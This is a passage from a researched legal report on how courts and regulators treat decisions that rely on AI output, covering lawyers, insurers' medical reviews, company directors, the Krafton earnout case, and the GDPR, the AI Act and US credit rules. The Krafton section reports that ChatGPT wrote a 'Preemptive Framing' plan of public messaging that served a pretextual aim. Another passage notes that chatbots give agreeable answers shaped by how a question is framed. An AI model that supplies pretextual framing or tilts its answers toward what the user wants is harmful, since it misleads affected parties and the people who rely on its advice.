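American lawyers have similar duties. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, require lawyers to exercise independent judgment, give candid advice, and explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions. The association applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, lawyers must understand what their tools can and cannot do and may not hand their professional judgment over to them. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, quotes the opinion as requiring "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task.

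Under the opinion, a lawyer doesn't have to report every use of AI to the client, but should consult the client when its output, such as an estimate of how a lawsuit will end, will influence a significant decision. For example, a client suing for $200,000 might have an offer of $50,000, and going to trial would cost another $20,000. If a program estimates the chance of winning at 30%, a trial is worth about $40,000 on average (30% of $200,000, less the costs), so the lawyer advises the client to settle. The two options are equal at 35%, and at 40% a trial would be worth about $60,000, so the advice to settle would be wrong.

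The client's choice therefore depends on a few percentage points that the lawyer may not be able to explain. If an email that helps the case turns up the next day, she can't say whether it lifts the chance above 35% unless she knows what the program took into account when it estimated 30%. She could meet her duty by making her own estimate from similar cases and telling the client how it compares with the program's. The program's record would still be useful, but mainly as a check on her estimate.

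Most of the publicized problems with lawyers' use of AI have involved court filings, where the duty is different. An advocate may make arguments she doesn't find convincing, so nobody expects them to be her own reasons for believing anything. But she does vouch that the authorities she cites exist and support her arguments. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court stressed that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred the lawyers involved to their regulators.

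Checking that cited cases exist protects the court from invented ones. It gives less protection to a client who asks for advice, because a lawyer can confirm that every case in an AI-written memo is real without considering whether the memo's conclusion fits the client's situation.

### Insurance doctors who sign denials

Health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, were rejecting claims in batches through a process called PxDx, which flagged treatments that did not match preset criteria for the patient's diagnosis. The doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that one medical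 director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at that pace.

Cigna disputes this account, arguing that the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works and when the company uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In its answer to one of the lawsuits, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

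The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The patients said their insurance plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's wording could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the process at 1.2 seconds a claim.

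Drozd treated who had made the decision as a separate question from whether it was right. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. But he let some of them continue with the claim that Cigna had broken its promise about who would decide, and they did not first have to show that a doctor would have approved payment. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota took a similar approach to a case against UnitedHealth, whose plan documents also described decisions by clinical staff and physicians.

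At that stage Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. Three of the six patients lost their claims about the process because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in other lawsuits. In a *Joint Stipulation* (August 2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

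California had long allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors approved or denied each claim. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, makes that argument harder. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by calling its system something else. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that the law aligns with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans.

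Properly reviewing 300,000 denials at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months. An insurer could reasonably object that many denials just apply automatic coverage rules, as when a bill pairs a test with a diagnosis for which the plan never covers it. In those cases, the honest explanation to the patient is that the bill failed such a rule, not that a doctor found the treatment unnecessary.

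SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and software can draft the clinical reasons that a denial letter must contain. An insurer's letter to the treating doctor refusing a request must also give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, and this requirement may do more to reveal whether that clinician considered the case. The treating doctor can call and ask, for example, why the patient's earlier scan did not change the result. A clinician who had signed the denial in a batch without reading the file would have to open it to answer.

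## Company directors and executives who follow AI advice

A company director who votes to close a factory usually does not have to explain the decision to anyone, unlike an insurer's doctor, who must tell a patient why treatment was refused. Company law mainly requires directors to inform themselves and act honestly in the company's interests, so they can follow an AI recommendation without stating a reason. Their reasons matter when someone accuses them of a hidden motive, or when a contract limits the grounds on which they may act.

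### The business judgment rule

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts shape much of the country's company law. Under the *business judgment rule*, a Delaware court presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court upholds any decision it can attribute to a rational business purpose.

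The directors need not have had that purpose in mind. Suppose the directors of a supermarket chain close 12 shops because an AI system recommends it. When a shareholder sues, the company's lawyer points out that the rents were about to rise. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, the court could accept this explanation even if none of them had thought about rents. A court applying the *Chenery* rule to a public agency would not consider a reason that came from the agency's lawyers.

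The difference is defensible. Judges have no special skill at choosing where to run supermarkets, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every failed plan would take too few risks. Shareholders can also sell their shares or vote the directors out, but the warehouse worker can't choose another referee.

Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions on the assumption that the directors used their own judgment. Montagnani and Passador (2026) call AI in the boardroom "a problem of justification" for this reason. If a board approves whatever its AI system recommends, there may be no human judgment for the court to defer to. Delaware law addresses part of this problem by requiring directors to be informed.

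### When a court asks for the real motive

Directors lose the rule's protection if they act in bad faith, for example by deliberately pursuing something other than the company's interests. If they stand to gain personally from a deal, a court may require them to prove that it was fair. An AI recommendation doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A chairwoman who wants to sell a subsidiary to her brother could keep rewording her question until the system names him as the best buyer.

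A court can also overturn a lawful act because of its purpose. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), directors facing a challenge from dissident shareholders moved the annual meeting about five weeks earlier, which left the dissidents little time to campaign. The company's rules allowed the change, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed it because the directors were trying to keep themselves in office.

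Directors' real beliefs can also matter when they choose to state reasons. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors urged shareholders to approve a merger and described $42 a share as a high value. The US Supreme Court held that such a statement can break federal law if the directors didn't believe it, but only if it also misled shareholders about what the shares were worth. A director who publicly endorses an AI's valuation without believing it would therefore be safe from this kind of claim if the valuation turned out to be sound.

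### A price that nobody examined

The best-known case on informed decisions is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after hearing a 20-minute presentation. They had not read the merger agreement or seen any study of the company's value.

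Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, even though they were experienced and the price was far above the market price. The $55 figure was based on calculations of whether the company's cash flow could repay a buyer's loans, not on what the company was worth. The directors did not find this out before they voted.

An AI tool could have given the directors a 60-page valuation in time for the meeting, and they would have looked much better prepared. But if the tool, too, had calculated what a buyer could afford rather than what the company was worth, they would have made the same mistake. A director can ask what a figure measures without knowing how the model works.

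Directors who are careless in this way now seldom have to pay damages. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to shield their directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. As the Delaware Department of State explains, this protection doesn't cover breaches of the duty of loyalty. A director who carelessly follows bad AI advice may therefore face less personal risk than one who uses good advice to hide a conflict of interest.

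### Whether an AI system counts as an expert

Delaware also protects directors who rely on other people. Under section 141(e) of its company statute, which *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) quotes in full, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expert competence.

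An AI system does not fit this wording well. An article on Mondaq argues that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgment, so a board can rely on it only through the people who use and validate it. According to the National Law Review, California's statute is similarly limited to statements from listed kinds of people.

A board could try to bring AI advice within section 141(e) in several ways. The safest is for a finance officer to check the system's analysis and present it as her own, but this fails if the directors know that she only forwarded the output. A board might instead rely on the system's supplier, since a company can be a legal person, but the supplier would need expertise in the subject of the advice and not just in software. The weakest argument is that a saved chatbot answer is one of the company's "records", because accepting it would let directors avoid the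 requirement of expert competence by saving a file.

The business judgment rule may still protect directors who fall outside section 141(e) if they were properly informed. But section 141(e) is stricter about directors' actual reasons than the business judgment rule. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court said a shareholder can overcome the section 141(e) defence by showing that the directors did not actually rely on the expert. A director who never opened the expert's report, or who had made up her mind before it arrived, can't use the defence, because the report was not a genuine reason for her decision.

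A board's reliance on AI also has to stay reasonable over time. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), a board may get little protection if it adopts an AI system, delegates all oversight of it and never reconsiders whether relying on it makes sense.

### Stricter tests in Germany and Australia

German law sets out in more detail what directors must do before they rely on advice. In the *ISION* case (2011), board members of an internet company defended an unlawful share issue by pointing to their lawyers' advice. The Federal Court of Justice held that directors who lack expertise can rely on an adviser only if the adviser is independent and competent in the field, and the directors supply full information and check the answer for plausibility.

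The same court explained in 2015 that directors have to ask whether the adviser had the necessary information, took it into account, and gave consistent answers to the questions that would occur to a non-lawyer. They don't have to repeat the legal analysis.

Australia's *Centro* ruling (2011) shows that directors must do some tasks themselves, even when they have good advisers. The 2007 accounts of Centro, a shopping-centre group, listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Although management had prepared the accounts and a large accounting firm had audited them, the Federal Court of Australia found that the directors had breached their duties. They should have read the accounts carefully and compared them with what they already knew about the company's debts. The directors complained about the volume of their board papers, but the judge replied that a board can control how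 much information it receives.

An AI summary could help directors with the volume of material they have to read, but a summary of the accounts would not have been enough for Centro's directors. A faithful summary would have repeated the error in the accounts, which the directors could have caught by remembering which loans were due soon.

### Testing an AI's legal advice

To see how the German conditions apply to AI, suppose Keller, a director of a German pump manufacturer, wants to sell to a foreign company. Sanctions law forbids the sale if a sanctioned person owns more than half of the buyer, directly or through other companies. Keller asks an AI system, which replies that the sale is lawful because the one sanctioned shareholder owns 40%.

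Keller can judge a lawyer's competence by checking their qualifications and experience. To judge the AI's competence, she would need its results on tests about sanctions, marked by specialists. A good score on a general law exam would be much weaker evidence. She also needs to know how up to date its information is, because governments often change their sanctions lists.

The 2015 ruling requires advisers to be independent, which means reaching their answer without instructions about the result. Asking "May we sell these pumps?" avoids the instruction contained in "Explain why we may sell these pumps." Even mentioning that the company badly needs the order can influence the answer, and the chatbot in the donation experiment was similarly agreeable. Keller could ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the answer she hopes for.

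Keller gave the AI incomplete information. The upload included the buyer's share register but not a forgotten report showing that the sanctioned man owns another company, which holds a further 15%. This brings his total to 55% and makes the sale illegal. A sanctions lawyer would probably have asked about indirect holdings. The AI might have asked too, or it might have answered from the documents it had.

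*Plausibility.* If Keller has read the report, she can see without being a lawyer that the answer mentions the 40% but omits the 15%. But she probably wouldn't notice if the system had got the law wrong. If it had all the documents but put the limit at 60%, it would still approve the sale, and its answer would be clear and consistent.

The plausibility check assumes that someone competent has already got the law right. That assumption is reasonable for a specialist lawyer, who is also liable for bad advice, but weak for an AI system that nobody has tested on such questions, however well it writes. No German court appears to have accepted an AI system as an adviser under *ISION*, so Keller would be wise to have a lawyer confirm the rule.

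Even when an AI meets all four conditions, the director would rely on it for part of her reason. She would know the facts of the sale as well as Baker knows her file, but she would take the legal limit on trust, as Cruz does with the whole decision. The law allows this because it doesn't require every director to be a lawyer.

### Krafton and the $250 million payment

A chief executive's use of a chatbot became evidence in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), which Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery decided on 16 March 2026. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an *earnout*, an extra payment that depended on later sales. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, with the total capped at $250 million.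 Revenue of about $150 million would earn the full amount.

The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including when to release games. Krafton could dismiss them only for a few serious causes, such as intentional dishonesty.

The studio planned to release an early version of its game Subnautica 2 in August 2025. Krafton's main forecast was that it would then owe $191.8 million, about twice what it thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not remove the debt and could lead to a lawsuit.

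Kim consulted ChatGPT, which told him that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He followed its suggestion to form a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. The chatbot also wrote a strategy in case there was no deal. Under the heading "Preemptive Framing", it advised Krafton to keep repeating that its highest priority was protecting quality and fans' trust. It also recommended securing the rights to publish the game and preparing material for a legal defence.

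Krafton followed most of this plan. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites and blocked the studio from publishing on Steam, the main online shop for its games. On 1 July it dismissed all three leaders. The reasons it gave changed with the audience and over time:

| When in 2025 | Audience | Concern or reason |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Krafton colleagues, in private | The contract was a bad deal and the earnout too large |
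| 1 July | The three leaders, in their dismissal letters | They intended to release the game too early |
| 4 August | The court | The game was not ready for release |
| By September | The court | The founders had reduced their roles, and all three had downloaded company data |

The reason in the letters had some basis, since some Krafton executives had said that the game lacked content. But Park had told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape, and Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Krafton dropped this reason before the trial, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the game was ready.

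She rejected both replacement grounds as pretextual. Neither the founders' reduced work nor the data downloads were intentionally dishonest. The founders had cut back openly, and Krafton had known about it. Downloading the data was wrong, but the three leaders had done it to protect the studio's work, kept the files confidential and returned them.

She added that these grounds would have failed even if they had met the contract's definition. A rule called *mend the hold* stops a party from defending its action in court with a ground it knew about but did not use at the time. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles, so it could not rely on them. It learned about the downloads only after the dismissals, so it could rely on those if it proved that it would have dismissed the three for the downloads alone. The judge did not believe that it would have, given what Kim had written about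 the earnout.

Contract law is therefore strict about parties changing their reasons, but it doesn't always require the reason that actually motivated the decision. If Krafton had discovered in August that Gill had secretly sold the game's code to a rival, it could probably have used that to defend firing him in July, even though that couldn't have been why it fired him.

### What the Krafton case leaves open

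The decision depended on an unusual contract. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's managers for almost any business reason, but this contract permitted dismissal only for certain causes. A belief that the game was unready was not one of them, so it would not have justified the dismissals even if it was sincere.

Kim also had his own motive before he consulted ChatGPT. Unlike Doyle, he knew what he wanted, and the chatbot suggested how to get it and supplied messages. He was already considering dismissals, and the parts of the plan that the judge quoted don't recommend them, although the law firm Sidley's article *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* calls Gill's dismissal "ChatGPT-informed". A human consultant could have written much the same strategy. The case therefore provides little evidence about directors who sincerely follow an AI's recommendation.

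A second phase of the case would have examined motive more directly. Krafton had promised not to take any action whose "primary business purpose" was to deprive the sellers of the earnout, so the court would have had to decide what Krafton's main purpose was, but the parties settled first. *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026) reported that Krafton announced the end of the lawsuit on 1 July 2026 without disclosing the terms. According to PCGamesN's *Krafton agrees to pay bonuses to Subnautica 2 devs* (2026), every employee of the studio will receive a bonus. Gill, the only one of the three whom the court had reinstated, agreed to leave again.

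### Chat records as evidence of motive

Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, warn companies that courts may treat chatbot conversations as evidence of their motives. Legal privilege, which keeps advice from a lawyer confidential, didn't protect Kim's conversations because, as Sidley points out, he had not obtained the advice through a lawyer. He admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant logs. The judge could still read the strategy because Kim had shared it with a colleague, and she knew about the "difficult to cancel" answer because he had complained about it to Park.

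Ordinary messages between colleagues show, at least as clearly as the chatbot's plan, that people were choosing public explanations while they worked on a different problem in private. When the head of strategy suggested in late June that a takeover might be easier than a deal, Kim replied, "Set a date." He had also written that the message to fans was meant to win their support and "legal validation of our legitimacy".

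Chat records are useful for checking a board's stated reasons because they are dated and preserve the question as well as the answer. Suppose a board closed a factory on Thursday and its minutes gave energy costs as the reason. If the chairman had asked a chatbot on Monday for "reasons to close the plant that won't upset the union", that reason would look doubtful. If he had asked it to compare energy costs at two factories, the chat record would support the minutes.

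But prompts don't always show a person's reasons for a decision. A careful director might ask a chatbot for the best case for a plan she opposes, or for a tactful way to explain a decision she made for good reasons. Kim also did not necessarily share every aim in the strategy the chatbot wrote. His later conduct is better evidence of his reasons, because Krafton carried out most of the plan. Even then, one executive's chats don't show why the other members of a board voted as they did.

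Chat records are better at exposing a pretext than at showing whether someone thought about a recommendation. If a director asks an AI which of two suppliers to choose and votes for the one it recommends, the chat record will be the same whether she weighed the recommendation or simply trusted it.

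## What a person needs in order to contest the decision

The leaders of Krafton's studio could answer each new ground for their dismissal because they had lawyers and a trial. Someone refused a grant or loan usually gets one letter and perhaps a few weeks to reply. *Contestability* is her practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed if the challenge is sound.

To contest a decision, a person needs to know the grounds for it and be able to respond to them in front of someone who can change the outcome, and a sound response has to affect that outcome. An explanation gives her only the grounds. A lender could give a customer a complete and accurate account of its scoring model and still refuse to reconsider its decision. A person can also contest a decision without an explanation if the law lets her have someone else decide the whole case again, but she would have to guess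 which evidence to bring.

### The postmark

Suppose Lind, a homeowner, applies to her city for an insulation grant. The rules accept applications posted by 31 March. Hers arrives on 4 April, and an official called Hale refuses it as late. Lind then produces her posting receipt, postmarked 30 March.

If Hale refused the application only because he thought it was late, the postmark showing it was on time leaves him with no reason to refuse it. He then has to withdraw the refusal and consider whether the applicant's house qualifies.

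Now suppose an AI system had scored her application at 41 out of 100. Hale turns down everything below 50, so he decided to refuse and then searched the file for a reason to cite. The postmark disproves the reason in the letter, but Hale still means to refuse because the score is still 41. He writes that her builder's quote has no date. She sends a dated one, and he finds that a form lacks a signature. If each exchange takes six weeks, three take more than four months, and the year's money may be gone by then.

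The score might be low because the system confused Lind's house with a neighbour's, which the city insulated in 2022. She could correct that mistake with a single document, but nobody has told her about it.

Hale could have written honestly that he refuses any application with a score below 50. Lind would then have known to ask about the score, but would not have known what had lowered it. To contest the decision, Lind needs to know both that the score was Hale's reason and what produced the score.

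### Whether adequate reasons are enough

A defender of the city could say that Hale's motives don't matter. Lind is entitled to a correct decision, and if a stated ground is true and sufficient for refusal, she has received one. If the undated quote really disqualified her, it would be odd to pay her just because Hale noticed it second. A court can also check whether a quote has a date much more easily than it can determine Hale's motives.

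The postmark case seems to refute this view, because Lind gave a complete answer and it changed nothing. The best reply is to add a rule that Hale must state every ground in his first letter and the city cannot add others later. Under that rule, the postmark would be enough to win the case, whatever Hale had been thinking. American courts already hold agencies to a similar rule, although an agency can often make a new decision on new grounds.

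This reply works well where the rules leave the official no choice. But it gives him an incentive to write a long list. Hale could ask the AI for every possible fault and send Lind eleven grounds, each sufficient for refusal. If she has an independent 80% chance of defeating each ground, her chance of defeating all eleven is about 9%. A duty to state only the grounds he acted on would spare her most of the work of contesting them.

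The reply is also weaker where the city has discretion. Suppose the city is allowed to overlook an undated quote, and 100 applications have this fault. It pays the 70 that scored at least 50 and refuses the other 30, citing the undated quote each time. That reason is true and legally sufficient in all 30 cases, but it doesn't explain why the city refused those applicants and paid the other 70. Lind's best argument would be that the city pays other people with undated quotes, but she would have to know about their applications to make it.

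A false reason can also hide which rights a person has. Some data-protection rights apply only if no human meaningfully took part in the decision. If Hale writes as though he had assessed the file himself, Lind may never learn that she could have asked how the system scored her.

Adequate reasons can therefore be enough for a person to contest a decision made under fixed rules, if the agency has to keep to a short list of grounds from the start. Where officials have discretion, the person also needs to know which grounds the officials used.

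### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, but the two rulings discussed here interpret the original text.

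The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organization could have a person sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

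The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (quoted in the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). It relied on the German court's statement that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the Court had ruled otherwise, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, claimed not to make the decision.

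The test in the ruling is how people use a score, not who signs the decision. The ruling doesn't define how much reliance is "strong", and frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove it, because Baker, the referee who checks each draft against the file, would also agree with an accurate system most of the time. Lenders' decisions in cases where the rest of the file clearly contradicts the score would be more informative.

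SCHUFA's scores went to other companies, so the ruling does not directly cover a city that uses its own system. But under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, an organization cannot avoid the article through token human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. If Hale refuses every application with a score below 50 without considering anything else, Lind has a good argument that the decision was solely automated, but she would still have to find out that he works this way.

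### An explanation of the method actually used

Once Article 22 applies, the GDPR's right of access entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

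CK received an explanation for a result that contradicted the phone company's refusal, so it gave her nothing to rebut. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the profile that had led the company to refuse her.

The CJEU held that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. In this report's terms, the explanation has to be faithful, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough. The Court reasoned that people can't fully use their right to challenge a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

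The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet it, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose a company requires a score of 50, and a customer scores 44 partly because of an unpaid bill that belongs to someone with the same name. If her score without the bill would be 57, correcting the error would get her the contract. But she also needs to know what else is lowering her score if removing the bill would only raise it to 47.

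Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that explanations of complex models can give people what they need to contest a decision. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values only approximate a model's reasoning, so he thinks they are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret.

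His criticism is sound for explanations that claim to describe the model's reasoning. It has less force against the kind of explanation the Court suggested, because a company can remove the unpaid bill, run the model again and observe the new score directly, even if nobody understands the model. But this test covers only the changes the company chooses, and a language model may need many runs because its answers can vary.

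Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that a trade secret protected its method. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally refused access when it would reveal a business secret.

This lets a judge compare the explanation with the real method, which CK could not do herself. The process can also be very slow. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment considered the existing explanation sufficient. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then returned to Vienna.

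### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI output, including many that a human makes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a system on the Act's main list of high-risk uses. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems used in employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

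Before the EU adopted the Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, questioned what this right would add to the GDPR. Mainly, it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If Hale weighs the score alongside the builder's quote, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply, but Article 86 of the Act could.

How much Lind would learn under Article 86 would depend on what "role" means. The city might take it to mean the system's role in the procedure as designed, and reply that the system gives advice and an official makes the final decision. To contest the refusal, Lind needs to know what effect the score had in her case. Reading "role" to mean that effect fits the article's purpose better, but the text doesn't clearly require it. Article 86 also doesn't entitle her to a new decision, so she would need some other right of appeal.

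When the right takes effect is also complicated. The amended application dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and don't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But for systems on this list, the 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones several other sections to 2 December 2027. Those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

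Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, but the rules that decide which systems it covers are not. The safest reading is that people can't count on the right until 2 December 2027. Someone refused before then could argue that the list already exists and that the legislature chose not to postpone Article 86, but no court appears to have decided the point.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

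Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The government can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

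*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that the new UK rules, which apply from 5 February 2026, replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system. Organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, they must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards".

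Cruz, who signs because the system is usually right, could pass or fail the new test, depending on whether having the power to change a decision is enough. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Cruz has both powers, though she doesn't use them. But the article also calls for "active and genuine" involvement, which she doesn't provide.

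The wording of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* supports the stricter reading. For the intelligence services, it defines a decision as entirely automated if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. For everyone else, Parliament chose a different test, "meaningful human involvement", so a mere opportunity to intervene is probably not enough.

The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft for consultation in March. The draft's part on safeguards covers human intervention and how people can contest decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) for the draft mentions evidence that organizations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

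The test gives organizations an incentive to claim that their staff consider every case, because an organization that admits its staff merely follow a score has to provide the safeguards. One that makes the claim can avoid the safeguards unless someone disproves it. Human intervention after a challenge has a similar weakness, because the second official may simply trust the same score. In some police cases, the Act addresses this by requiring people to ask how far the reconsidered result also came from profiling, but the general rules don't include that requirement.

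### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights, but it has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the necessary score.

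The official commentary on Regulation B is unusually close to a requirement of genuine reasons. The lender must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the source of those factors depends on how it reached the decision:

- If a person judged the application, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed.
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, they must relate to factors in the score.
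- If the score was borderline and a person then refused the application, they must come from both stages.

A loan officer would break this rule if she did what Hale did and, after the score had led to a refusal, searched the file and cited a problem the score had ignored. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" could be enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether two more months in her job would have made a difference.

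The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in circulars from 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complex to understand, and that ticking the nearest item on a standard form is not enough if the real reason is something else. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, which makes no exception for decisions by a model.

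Identifying the main reasons for a refusal can still be difficult when a model uses hundreds of pieces of information. Lenders often rank the reasons with attribution methods like those Douglas criticizes, and two methods can rank them differently for the same refusal. An applicant has little chance of discovering this from a notice with four short phrases.

The Act also does not require the lender to reconsider when she replies. If the refusal relied on a credit report, a separate law lets her dispute errors with the company that produced it. Even if she succeeds, she may have to apply for the loan again.

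### What each rule reveals

The table shows what a person can learn under each rule. Public officials may also have to explain their decisions under the separate reason-giving duties described earlier.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Human's reasons | System's logic | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | No | Yes, as actually applied | Usually |
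| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on listed high-risk systems | Yes, at least the main elements of the decision | Only the system's role | No |
| UK rules from 2026 | Those without meaningful human involvement | No | Yes, through the right of access | Yes |
| US credit rules | Refusals of credit | Yes, if a person judged the application | The main factors scored, but not how they counted | No |

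The American rule is the only one in the table that clearly requires both kinds of disclosure when a score and a person each contributed to a refusal, but it applies only to credit. In Europe, someone refused in this way may learn less about the system than if no human had been involved. Suppose Hale had given the score and the builder's quote equal weight. Lind probably could not use Article 22 to find out how the system scored her. Under Article 86 she would learn that a score had played a part, but not necessarily that the system had confused her house with her neighbour's.

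## Working practices meant to keep the reasons genuine

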